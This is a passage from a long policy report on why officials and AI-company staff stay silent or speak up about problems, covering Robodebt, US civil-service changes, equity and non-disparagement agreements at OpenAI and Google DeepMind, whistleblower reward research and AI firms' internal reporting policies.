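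In March 2026, eleven years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, the anti-corruption investigation found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people. Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and neither faced prosecution because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence. An official in 2015 who had foreseen this would have had much more reason to worry about her manager's deadline than about an inquiry.

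### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The US government has recently made some officials' jobs less secure deliberately. In October 2020 President Trump issued an order creating Schedule F, a category of policy-related posts whose holders the government could dismiss at will. According to the political scientist Rachel Potter, some estimates put the number of these posts at 50,000, compared with about 4,000 existing political posts. President Biden revoked the order before agencies had fully carried it out. Trump revived it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and the Office of Personnel Management issued final rules in February 2026.

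The government argues that voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and that officials he can't remove may quietly delay it or do it badly. Under Trump's order, officials in these posts need not support him personally, but must carry out his policies faithfully and to the best of their ability.

Some evidence supports this concern. Potter describes a study in which contracts were more likely to run late or over budget when the procurement officer belonged to a different party from the president. The study attributed this to low morale among officials who felt out of step with the government, rather than to sabotage. Another study found that officials time new regulations strategically, which sometimes frustrates the president and sometimes helps him. Overall, Potter finds no agreement that tenured officials systematically work against presidents.

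Critics worry that the president and the public would hear less from officials. Research on agencies with more political appointees gives this view some support. In a test with freedom-of-information requests to 132 federal agencies, those under closer political control answered more slowly, although their answers were no worse. Another study found that agencies with more politically appointed managers were less responsive to requests for information from members of Congress, and favoured members from the president's party. In Brazil, where President Bolsonaro replaced many career officials with political appointees, staff told researchers that they kept quiet out of fear or resignation.

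None of these studies tested at-will employment itself, and the American ones compared agencies that differ in many other ways. All but the Brazilian study also concern what officials tell outsiders. An appointee might hear more from his own staff than a stranger would, because they trust him to be on the same side. But that trust seems unlikely to help when the bad news is about his own plan.

The administration also changed how agencies appraise senior executives, the career managers who work just below political appointees. Their appraisals now cover how faithfully they administer the law and the president's policies, and only about 30% of them can receive one of the top two ratings. Almost all of them used to receive one, so a new administration could learn very little from the ratings.

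A cap of this kind can penalise candour without anyone intending it. Suppose ten executives all do good work but only three can get a top rating, so their boss has to mark seven lower. An executive who objected to his plan is an easy choice, and he may sincerely believe that she was less helpful than the others. She could reply that she was being faithful to the law, but he decides which part of the criterion counts for more.

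### What happened to the staff who signed dissent letters

In the summer of 2025, employees of several federal agencies signed open letters criticising their leaders, who responded in different ways. The Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 signatories on leave, accused them of undermining the administration's agenda and later dismissed some of them. In August, the Federal Emergency Management Agency suspended about 30 employees a day after they openly signed a letter warning that cuts had weakened its ability to handle disasters. Most of the other signatories had withheld their names. At the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, the director initially said that respectful dissent was productive, and he met some of the critics.

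These letters were public attacks on policy, so the cases don't show how the agencies treat a private warning. Leaders can reasonably object when staff campaign against decisions that elected politicians are entitled to make. But an employee who sees a colleague lose her job over a letter about disaster response may not distinguish between public criticism and a private warning, especially if her own concern is on the same subject.

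Survey evidence on this is thin. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed staff who had reported wrongdoing. About a third of those identified as the source said they had suffered reprisals or threats. These answers reflect employees' own perceptions, and the government could not dismiss them at will at the time. The administration cancelled the 2025 edition of the main annual survey of federal staff, which had long asked whether they could report a violation of the law without fear of reprisal. That removed the simplest way to compare answers before and after the changes.

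An older survey, which Potter summarises, found that senior federal officials who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to plan to leave and less likely to build expertise, for example by consulting outside specialists. If the same happens under the new rules, agencies will lose warnings because officials have left or never learned enough to notice the fault. That loss will be less visible than if officials were silenced.

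### When pressure brings problems out

Outside pressure can give officials a reason to disclose problems. The anti-corruption investigators doubted that Morrison would have kept quiet about a misleading proposal, because an experienced minister would have expected the deception to come out and damage his government. If he was sure enough of that, telling the cabinet would have been safer.

Officials can reason like the safety lead whose silence could also get her dismissed. Suppose a warning would do an official 20 units of harm, through lost favour and a worse rating, while an investigation that finds she knew and said nothing would do her 60. If public attention raises the chance of such an investigation to 40%, silence does her 24 units of harm on average, so she speaks up.

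Now suppose she has already kept quiet about the same problem for two years. She still loses 20 by warning, but a warning may also lead people to ask when she first knew. If there is a 50% chance that they find out, and she would then lose another 60, her expected loss from warning is 50, and she continues to say nothing. Scrutiny that would make a newcomer speak up therefore makes her hide the problem more carefully. Wilson's position in 2017 was a little like this, since an honest answer to the Ombudsman would have revealed that she had not made sure Human Services kept its word.

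An AI company that comes under investigation may therefore hear more about new faults and less about old ones. It could change this by promising not to punish people for reporting late, which in the example would bring what staff lose by warning back down to 20. Staff would have to believe the promise, and the company would have to accept that some people would escape blame for a long silence.

Officials can also protect themselves by avoiding decisions. The political scientist Erik Wang found that investigations during China's anti-corruption campaign made local officials propose fewer land-development projects. Approving a project creates a file that an investigator can examine, but an official is unlikely to be blamed for a project that never existed. Potter reports that rule-making in American agencies slows when career staff and political leaders disagree more about policy. The study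 she cites interprets the delay as caution, with agencies gathering more information and feedback before they act.

The effect of fear depends on what happens when the frightened person does nothing. A project stops if a Chinese official doesn't propose it, whereas a launch goes ahead if an evaluation lead does nothing, unless company rules require her signature. If they do, the same fear could make her refuse to approve even safe models. The result would be delays rather than accidents, and the company's leaders would soon want to change the rule.

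Pressure from the press or parliament is most likely to produce early warnings when officials expect the truth to come out, don't have to explain why they stayed silent earlier, and get blamed for inaction as well as for mistakes. None of these conditions held for most of the time Robodebt was running.

### Officials who answer to a commissioner instead

Officials might be more candid if politicians had less power over their careers. New Zealand has largely taken that power away. Its Public Service Commissioner, who is not a politician, appoints the chief executives of government departments for five-year terms, appraises them and decides whether to recommend them for another term. Ministers can comment but can't choose or remove them.

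Hartwich (2026), in *Who runs the country?*, argues that replacing chief executives' permanent jobs with fixed terms in 1988 only changed whom they try to please. The government hoped to make them more accountable to ministers, but they began to care most about the opinion of the commissioner, who controlled their next appointment. According to Hartwich, they now follow the commissioner's priorities and can resist ministers by slowing things down or burying a policy in reviews.

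Hartwich directs a think tank that business leaders support, and he argues mostly from how the system is structured. He concedes that officials who obstruct a policy leave no record of it, and that real legal problems and staff shortages also cause delay. A minister and an official may also disagree about whether the official was obstructing a policy or giving an unwelcome warning. His argument about reappointment is still hard to fault, and it doesn't depend on whether the commissioner's priorities are good.

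He prefers the German system. Ministers there can remove the few officials at the top of a department at any time, while career officials below them have permanent jobs and a legal duty to object to unlawful orders. A career official must first raise her objection with her immediate superior. If her superior confirms the order, she takes the objection to the next superior up. If that person also confirms it, she must carry it out but is no longer personally responsible. She must refuse, however, if the order is criminal or violates human dignity. Federal police officers used this procedure to challenge an interior minister's directives on turning people back at the border.

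Under a legal duty of this kind, an official who objects looks less disloyal than one who volunteers criticism, and her superior has to answer in a way that leaves him responsible. The duty would have suited Robodebt, where the doubt was whether the scheme was legal. It would help an evaluation lead much less, because releasing a risky model is often legal. A company would have to write its own duty to object when a release breaks its safety rules, and a release after 3 odd runs out of 200 might not break any of them.

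Hartwich admits that Germany's top officials may hesitate to challenge ministers on policy, since their duty to object covers only legality. He also treats Australia as a warning, because political leaders there gained power over departmental secretaries' jobs without creating a comparable duty or strong protection for the staff below them.

Others think the conflict between responsiveness and independence is exaggerated. IPPR's *Accountability and Responsiveness in the Senior Civil Service* (2013), a review for the British government, concluded from other countries' experience that ministers could have more control without politicising officials. It proposed that the prime minister choose heads of departments from a list of candidates approved by an independent commission, and appoint them for renewable four-year terms. Australia, one of the review's two main models, began Robodebt two years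 later. The independent list would keep out unqualified favourites, but qualified officials would still know that the prime minister decides whether to renew their terms.

Many senior officials say they stand up to politicians even under pressure. *Dancing on Ice* (Manzie and Hartley, 2013) draws on interviews with 17 of the most senior public servants in the United Kingdom, who spoke passionately about their integrity and impartial advice. One called standing firm under extreme pressure "a steel knickers moment". But the interviews included only people who had reached the top, and officials are unlikely to describe themselves as timid. They may well have stood firm in the cases they remember and softened their advice in others without noticing.

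Evidence from New Zealand and Australia together suggests that officials slant their advice in favour of whoever controls their next appointment. If the power to appoint an AI company's head of safety moved from the chief executive to the board, she would have less reason to play down a model's fault for the chief executive's sake, but more reason to hide her own team's mistakes from the board.

The company could also divide the power to dismiss her between the chief executive and the board. Suppose that after an unwelcome warning there is a 20% chance that the chief executive wants her gone and, independently, a 20% chance that the board does. Her risk of dismissal is 36% if either can dismiss her alone and 4% if both must agree. In practice the two would often talk first, so the real difference would be smaller.

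## Do pay and equity keep people quiet or make them report?

A head of safety may lose money by giving a warning, even if the chief executive can't fire her without others' approval. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar claims on the company's value), and a warning can reduce the value of her equity even if she keeps her job.

### How shares tie staff to their employer

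Resigning in protest costs an employee her unvested shares, just as a dismissal would. Many companies also set a minimum period, called a cliff, before any shares vest. Suppose a researcher is due $1.6 million in shares over four years, and nothing vests for the first six months. If she resigns after five months, she loses $200,000 in shares that would have vested a month later.

Vested shares also tie an employee to a private company, because she can't sell them on a stock market. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff often depend on tender offers, which are share sales that the company arranges and controls. An employee with $3 million in vested shares may be unable to use them to buy a house unless her employer lets her take part in the next sale.

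A public warning can also lower the company's value. If the value falls 2%, she loses $60,000. She can't avoid the loss by selling first, because insider-trading law generally forbids selling because of an unpublished fault that would matter to investors. A thousand colleagues with similar holdings would lose $60 million between them, and they would know who caused it. OpenAI's staff shared a financial interest like this in November 2023. When they signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, they were waiting for a share sale that would reportedly have valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put the sale in doubt. They may have signed for other reasons, such as loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse.

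A stock-market listing weakens some of these ties. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that its value fell from $1.5 trillion in the offering to $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Staff of a listed company can eventually sell shares without waiting for a tender offer, although newly listed companies usually make them wait some months. They also get used to large swings in the value of their shares. An employee with $3 million in Anthropic shares lost about $400,000 on that first day, so a possible loss of $60,000 might not decide whether she speaks up.

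Shares can also give an employee a reason to speak up, as they did for the safety lead who stood to gain from preventing a scandal. How strong that reason is depends on when she can sell. Suppose a fault will probably come to light in two years. The scandal costs her nothing if she can sell next month, but she loses money along with everyone else if she has to wait three years. Long holding periods make it more expensive to keep quiet about problems that surface slowly, but they also leave more of her money under her employer's control.

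### The exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the lifelong non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left OpenAI. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach of it.

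The roughly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000. A colleague with $20 million would have lost only a tenth of her wealth if she had lost the same amount. So the same threat deters some employees much more than others, and it probably deters those who are already rich the least.

Employers often pay departing staff extra in return for silence, and a leaver who turns down the money is no worse off. OpenAI's agreement threatened equity that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called such a threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Vox reported that in two cases leavers had seven days to sign, with what could be millions of dollars at stake. OpenAI had warned that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender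 offers, so it could have made their shares very hard to sell without taking them away.

The day after the first article, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on the last claim. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the provision, and Business Insider dates one that Altman signed to April 2023. He may have signed a long legal document without reading it closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

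Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that OpenAI said it had reversed the policy. CNBC reported that the company had also released former employees from the promise, unless it was mutual. AIWI repeats a claim from the online forum LessWrong that the agreements bound more than 500 people, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. Many more were probably released without announcing it.

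If Altman is right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat to take them did the company no harm as long as people signed. It stopped working when one person refused to sign and a journalist found out about it. An employer that relies on such a threat may get years of silence, then far worse publicity than the original criticism would have caused.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

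The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with any vested economic benefit. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff raise these concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous route existed, staff should try it first.

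The first principle leaves a large gap because it covers only vested benefits. The evaluation lead in the earlier example has $600,000 in vested shares and $1 million in unvested shares. If her company dismissed her for criticising it, she would keep the $600,000 but lose the $1 million. A company could close part of the gap by letting shares keep vesting while an employee disputes a dismissal, but it would then also pay some people it had dismissed for good reason.

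The research group LawAI says the dispute helped persuade legislators that AI staff needed their own law, which led to the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bill would cover lost equity, since a court might treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative. They suggest adding one sentence that names losing equity as a form of retaliation.

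### Jacob Coxon leaves before his shares vest

Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training at OpenAI for three years before moving to Anthropic in May 2026. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his managers about his fears for the future of AI and considered a safety job at the company. On September 8 he resigned instead and accused both companies, in a public post, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its staff must stay for six before their shares vest. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

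Coxon's departure shows that unvested shares don't stop everyone from leaving. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, which probably made his Anthropic shares easier to give up. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably until their stock vested. If so, vesting may delay some public warnings rather than prevent them.

The Standard reports that in November he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but kept them, explaining that he liked money. After people ridiculed him on social media, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Even before the promise, he was arguing against his own financial interest, because he had been calling for a slowdown that would probably lower the shares' value.

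Coxon's warning also differed from the kind an evaluation lead has to give. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps. He rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he revealed no secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

On October 5, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testified before the New York City Council at its speaker's request. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he said nobody yet knew how to control any AI system and that an emergency "kill switch" might help in the short term but would not be enough. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* quotes him as saying it was "more likely than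 not that humanity loses control to AI".

Someone who wants to make a general argument of this kind can resign first and then speak. An evaluation lead with an unclear test result needs to stay, because once she leaves she can't run the tests that would settle the matter. So she has to raise her concern while her employer still controls her unvested shares.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

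In Britain, some Google DeepMind contracts forbid staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. The clause became public on October 21, 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes both cases and what followed.

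Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. They wanted to be able to warn the public about AI and military contracts. One told the Washington Post that the public often learns of harms only when employees speak, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that new hires' contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment, though new hires may still have to avoid criticism while they work there. Existing contracts stayed as they were, and Google did not say whether it would change them. Current staff therefore have only an executive's assurance, which a later executive could reverse.

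Kirsch says he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. After he and Liguori went public, Google made concessions within nine days. It may already have been revising its terms, but staff could easily conclude that publicity works better than a formal disclosure.

Nobody has reported that DeepMind tied the clause to shares. To enforce it, Google would have to sue a former employee over criticism, which would be slow and embarrassing, and British law voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure. But one employee suspected that an unenforceable clause existed mainly to intimidate people. A 2026 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives that suspicion some support. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting concerns even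 when no court would enforce the agreements, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

These cases can't show how often equity keeps people quiet, but accounting researchers have looked for the effect at companies that published false accounts. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) that US companies granted to non-executive employees.

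Options lose value faster than shares when bad news comes out. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $40 each, and the share price is $50. Exercising the options today would earn her $100,000. If she exposes a fraud and the price drops by 30%, to $35, exercising them would earn her nothing. A colleague with $100,000 in ordinary shares would still have $70,000.

Call and his co-authors found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting. Among misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Both results are consistent with managers using options, deliberately or not, to give staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

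The companies in the study did not grant options at random, so other explanations remain. A company that inflates its profits looks as if it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies tend to grant options. A company that is secretly short of cash may use options to replace salary. These explanations would account for the extra grants, but they account less well for why whistleblowers were rarer where grants were larger, unless those companies also hid their frauds better or had more loyal staff.

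The finding applies only partly to AI companies. False accounts directly inflate the share price, so an employee who exposes them can be almost sure the price will fall. A fault in a model may have little effect on the price, especially if the company fixes it before release. But employees at a leading AI company often have far more money at stake than ordinary employees had in options at the companies Call and his co-authors studied.

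*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) measured the cost of dismissal more cleanly, and in a setting closer to safety. It used changes in unemployment benefits across American states. When benefits rose, making job loss less costly, workers made more complaints to regulators about dangers at work. State benefits are tiny compared with $1 million in shares, so the study doesn't show how much equity matters. But it suggests that people weigh the money they would lose even when the danger is physical and close to them.

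### Who exposes fraud, and what rewards add

If money can keep people quiet, it might also persuade them to report. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said the company had responded by dismissing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties.

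Dyck and his co-authors tested the effect of rewards using the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government and keep part of what the court recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Health care employees can often claim such a reward because the government pays for much of American health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% of those in other industries.

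The gap of 27 percentage points is large, but other differences between health care and other industries may explain some of it. False invoices may be easier for a nurse or billing clerk to recognise than false accounts are for an engineer, and professional duties may make medical staff more willing to report. Also, only a small share of the 216 cases came from health care.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) later addressed this objection in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by comparing cases under the same law, the False Claims Act. They used appeal-court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to earn. Where expected rewards rose, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in a settlement, so the extra suits don't seem to have been weak.

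The SEC has run a whistleblower award programme since 2011. It pays 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and by September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, concluded that the programme made accounting fraud less likely at companies where it added most to existing incentives. Researchers can only count detected frauds, but more whistleblowers should lead to more detection, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

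Large awards may be necessary because other compensation is so small. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, according to AIWI. He is still out of work.

### Do rewards weaken conscience?

Many safety researchers would say they report dangers because it is right, and a payment might weaken that motive or make colleagues doubt it. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, tested this by asking about 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. When employees found the misconduct seriously offensive, rewards added little, and a small reward could be less effective than a duty to report with no reward. A large reward made more difference when they found the misconduct less offensive.

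These answers were about imaginary cases. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used real money in a laboratory experiment where participants could report a manager whose rule-breaking helped the firm and hurt the public. Rewards made them considerably more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the effect of knowing that others would approve or disapprove. Participants had no career or friends to lose, so the experiment is better evidence about motives than about how large a reward real employees would need.

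Together, the two studies suggest that a token payment is a poor idea for safety staff, who mostly have strong moral reasons to report already. They are more often held back by what they would lose by reporting. If a company or a law protected them from those losses, it would not have to offer them a profit, and mixed motives would hardly be an issue.

### False reports and bypassed managers

Rewards may also attract people who have nothing real to report. If an award is worth $5 million and a flimsy report has a 1% chance of winning it, filing one is worth $50,000 on average, minus any expenses or penalties. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but more than 14,000 came from two people, so the total does not mean that thousands of employees were inventing frauds. Dyck and his co-authors also found no sign that the stronger rewards in health care produced more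 frivolous lawsuits. Under the False Claims Act, a court can make someone who brings a clearly frivolous case pay the company's legal costs.

The risk could be greater in AI safety, where an honest expert and an opportunist may report the same odd test result. Investigators can check a medical invoice against the treatment given, but a tester can often design a task on which a model behaves badly. A regulator would need specialists to judge such reports, and the best ones may work for the companies concerned.

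The SEC has said in several annual reports that roughly four-fifths of the insiders who won whistleblower awards had raised the matter internally first. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't win, but at least among winners, it is hard to reconcile with managers' fear that staff will go straight to a regulator for an award instead of telling anyone who could fix the problem. The SEC's rules also encourage internal reporting. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having come to it on the date of her internal report. Using the internal channel can also increase her award.

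Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the American schemes in 2014. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, they found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, and noted that only a few people received one. The research of 2021 and 2022 considerably weakens the finding about number and quality, but rewards are still rare, since the SEC's 444 awards are a tiny fraction of the tips it has received.

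### When there is no fine to share

Awards paid out of fines can't reward a warning about a danger that is legal, because there is no fine. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no awards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually adds them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The GAO lists the SEC and the IRS as agencies that pay awards, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the AI companies.

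A bill before the New York City Council in October 2026 would award 25% of the money the city recovers to the person whose complaint led to the recovery, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Another bill in the same package would set penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of its rules on testing and shutting down AI systems. If both applied, the complainant would receive at most $6,250 per violation. An employee who stood to lose $1 million in unvested shares would have to expose at least 160 violations to break even.

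Securities law offers larger rewards, at least in principle. If an AI company told investors that its models had passed a safety test when they had failed, that statement would be illegal even if the danger itself was not. If the company was fined $20 million, the employee who reported it would receive between $2 million and $6 million. Securities law works best when a company has lied, and it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they claim. It doesn't help an evaluation lead whose company has said little about the fault, or has described it accurately and plans to launch anyway.

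Awards paid from fines can also give employees a reason to wait. An employee who gets a dangerous launch stopped prevents the violation, so there is no fine and no award. If she waits until the company has released the model and broken the law, she might receive millions. The SEC can reduce an award when someone delays unreasonably, but it can't pay someone for preventing a violation.

A fund that didn't depend on fines could pay employees for early warnings that further tests confirm. Suppose speaking up costs an employee $80,000 on average. If her concern has a 20% chance of being right, the award would have to be $400,000 to cover that cost. If it has only a 2% chance, the award would have to be $4 million. Such a fund would therefore most help staff who already have good evidence. Staff with only weak early evidence would gain more from a rule that protected their shares whether or not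 they were right.

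## How do AI companies' internal reporting channels work?

Safety employees who want to keep their jobs and shares will usually raise a concern inside the company first. For internal reports, the company decides whom they can tell, who investigates and what counts as retaliation. Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI has published the most complete rules on this, in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy is dated January 12 and is more than four times as long as the 2024 version.

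### What OpenAI staff can report, and to whom

The policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, for example through fraud, harassment or a deliberate violation of OpenAI's AI policies. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards against a known risk and gaps in the launch process. The evaluation lead's concern about 3 odd runs out of 200 would easily qualify. It would still qualify if she turned out to be wrong, because good faith only requires a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention.

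OpenAI asks staff to discuss safety concerns during ordinary work where they can, such as in research discussions and launch meetings, because resolving them requires a lot of context. Employees who feel uncomfortable doing this, or think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

Staff may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. But OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, and it mentions protection for going public only in an appendix for staff in the European Union, where the law allows this in limited circumstances. It also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and it later accused the three safety researchers it dismissed of doing so.

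OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI says it can't see technical data that would identify the reporter. But if a report is about faulty logs that only five people have seen, a manager can narrow the possible reporters to those five, and the details that make the report convincing may narrow the list further.

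### Who looks into a safety concern

OpenAI follows a standard process for investigating reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days. Serious allegations may go to the board's audit committee.

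When an employee raises a safety concern at OpenAI, the Compliance team and experts in the subject check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (the company's internal safety committee) or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or they may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and warns that some employees will be dissatisfied with the result.

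This approach makes some sense, because a compliance officer can't judge whether 3 odd runs matter. It should work well when a warning has stalled before reaching top executives. It probably would have done little to help the two employees who warned top executives before the Hugging Face attack, because a reviewer could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision. The policy describes no way to appeal that conclusion, and no way for an employee to take a concern directly to the board's safety committee.

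### When a poor rating counts as retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissing or demoting someone, reducing her responsibilities, and subtler treatment such as repeatedly isolating her because she raised a concern. OpenAI adds an exception: "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management."

A company needs an exception like this. Without one, an employee who expected a bad review could raise a concern the week before and accuse her manager of retaliation when he rated her fairly. Managers might then distrust anyone who reported a problem.

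A poor rating is one of the easiest ways to punish someone. Colleagues notice a dismissal and lawyers can ask about it, but a rating is one person's judgement, and a manager can nearly always find a true reason to lower it. For example, if an evaluation lead has just tried to delay a launch, her manager could accurately write that she needs to work better with the product team.

Honest feedback can still penalize someone for escalating a concern. The people who gave a challenger lower ratings in Burris's experiment had no obvious reason to lie about a stranger. Similarly, the evaluation lead's decision to escalate a concern may lead her manager to sincerely believe that she has become less effective. Her lower rating would then fit both the definition of retaliation and the exception to it. OpenAI doesn't explain which should take priority.

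OpenAI's follow-up also comes too early to reliably catch a poor performance rating given in retaliation. Between 30 and 45 days after some investigations, such as those into harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may ask the person who made the report whether anyone has retaliated. It makes no similar commitment to people who raise safety concerns. Even if it did, an employee whose case closed at the end of February would hear from Compliance by mid-April but might not receive her yearly rating until December.

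### What Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI offer

Other leading developers have published less. The table shows what outside reviewers had established by January 2026. The scores out of 10 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which rated Google as a whole rather than Google DeepMind. "Route to the board" is the analysis's criterion for whether staff have a separate channel, such as a line to a board committee, for reports about senior executives.

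| Company | Policy published? | Anonymous reports? | Route to the board | Protection stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly, since December 2025 | Yes (10) | Partial (7) | No retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct only | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | Specific examples of banned retaliation (10) |
| Meta | In fragments at most | Yes (10) | Partial (5) | No examples of banned retaliation (0) |
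| xAI | Only a commitment in its safety framework | Partly (5) | None found (0) | General promise of protection, no examples (0) |

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that other, unpublished policies cover the rest. An employee could use this channel if the company skipped a required test, but perhaps not if a model passed every required test but behaved oddly in 3 runs out of 200. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is much wider.

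Anthropic collects anonymous reports through an outside provider, NAVEX, and sends them to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. This protects an employee whose complaint is about the officer, but may not help her much if the president supported the decision she is complaining about.

In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google said it relies on a public code of conduct and several internal policies. The institute gave it 7 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports. But Andreas Kirsch says the lifetime clause in his Google DeepMind agreement made no exception for such reports. Staff may therefore have signed contracts that lack a protection the company's policy promises.

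Meta scored 0 on the same criterion, and it has enforced such a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging the company, according to a British member of parliament cited by the Future of Life Institute. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

### How outside reviewers rated the policies

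In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published scores for AI companies' internal reporting systems, based on 29 criteria covering reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system and rules specific to AI safety. Google averaged 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. All five companies scored zero for letting staff appeal the outcome of an investigation, and zero for at least 12 months of monitoring for retaliation afterwards, which would be long enough to include a yearly performance rating.

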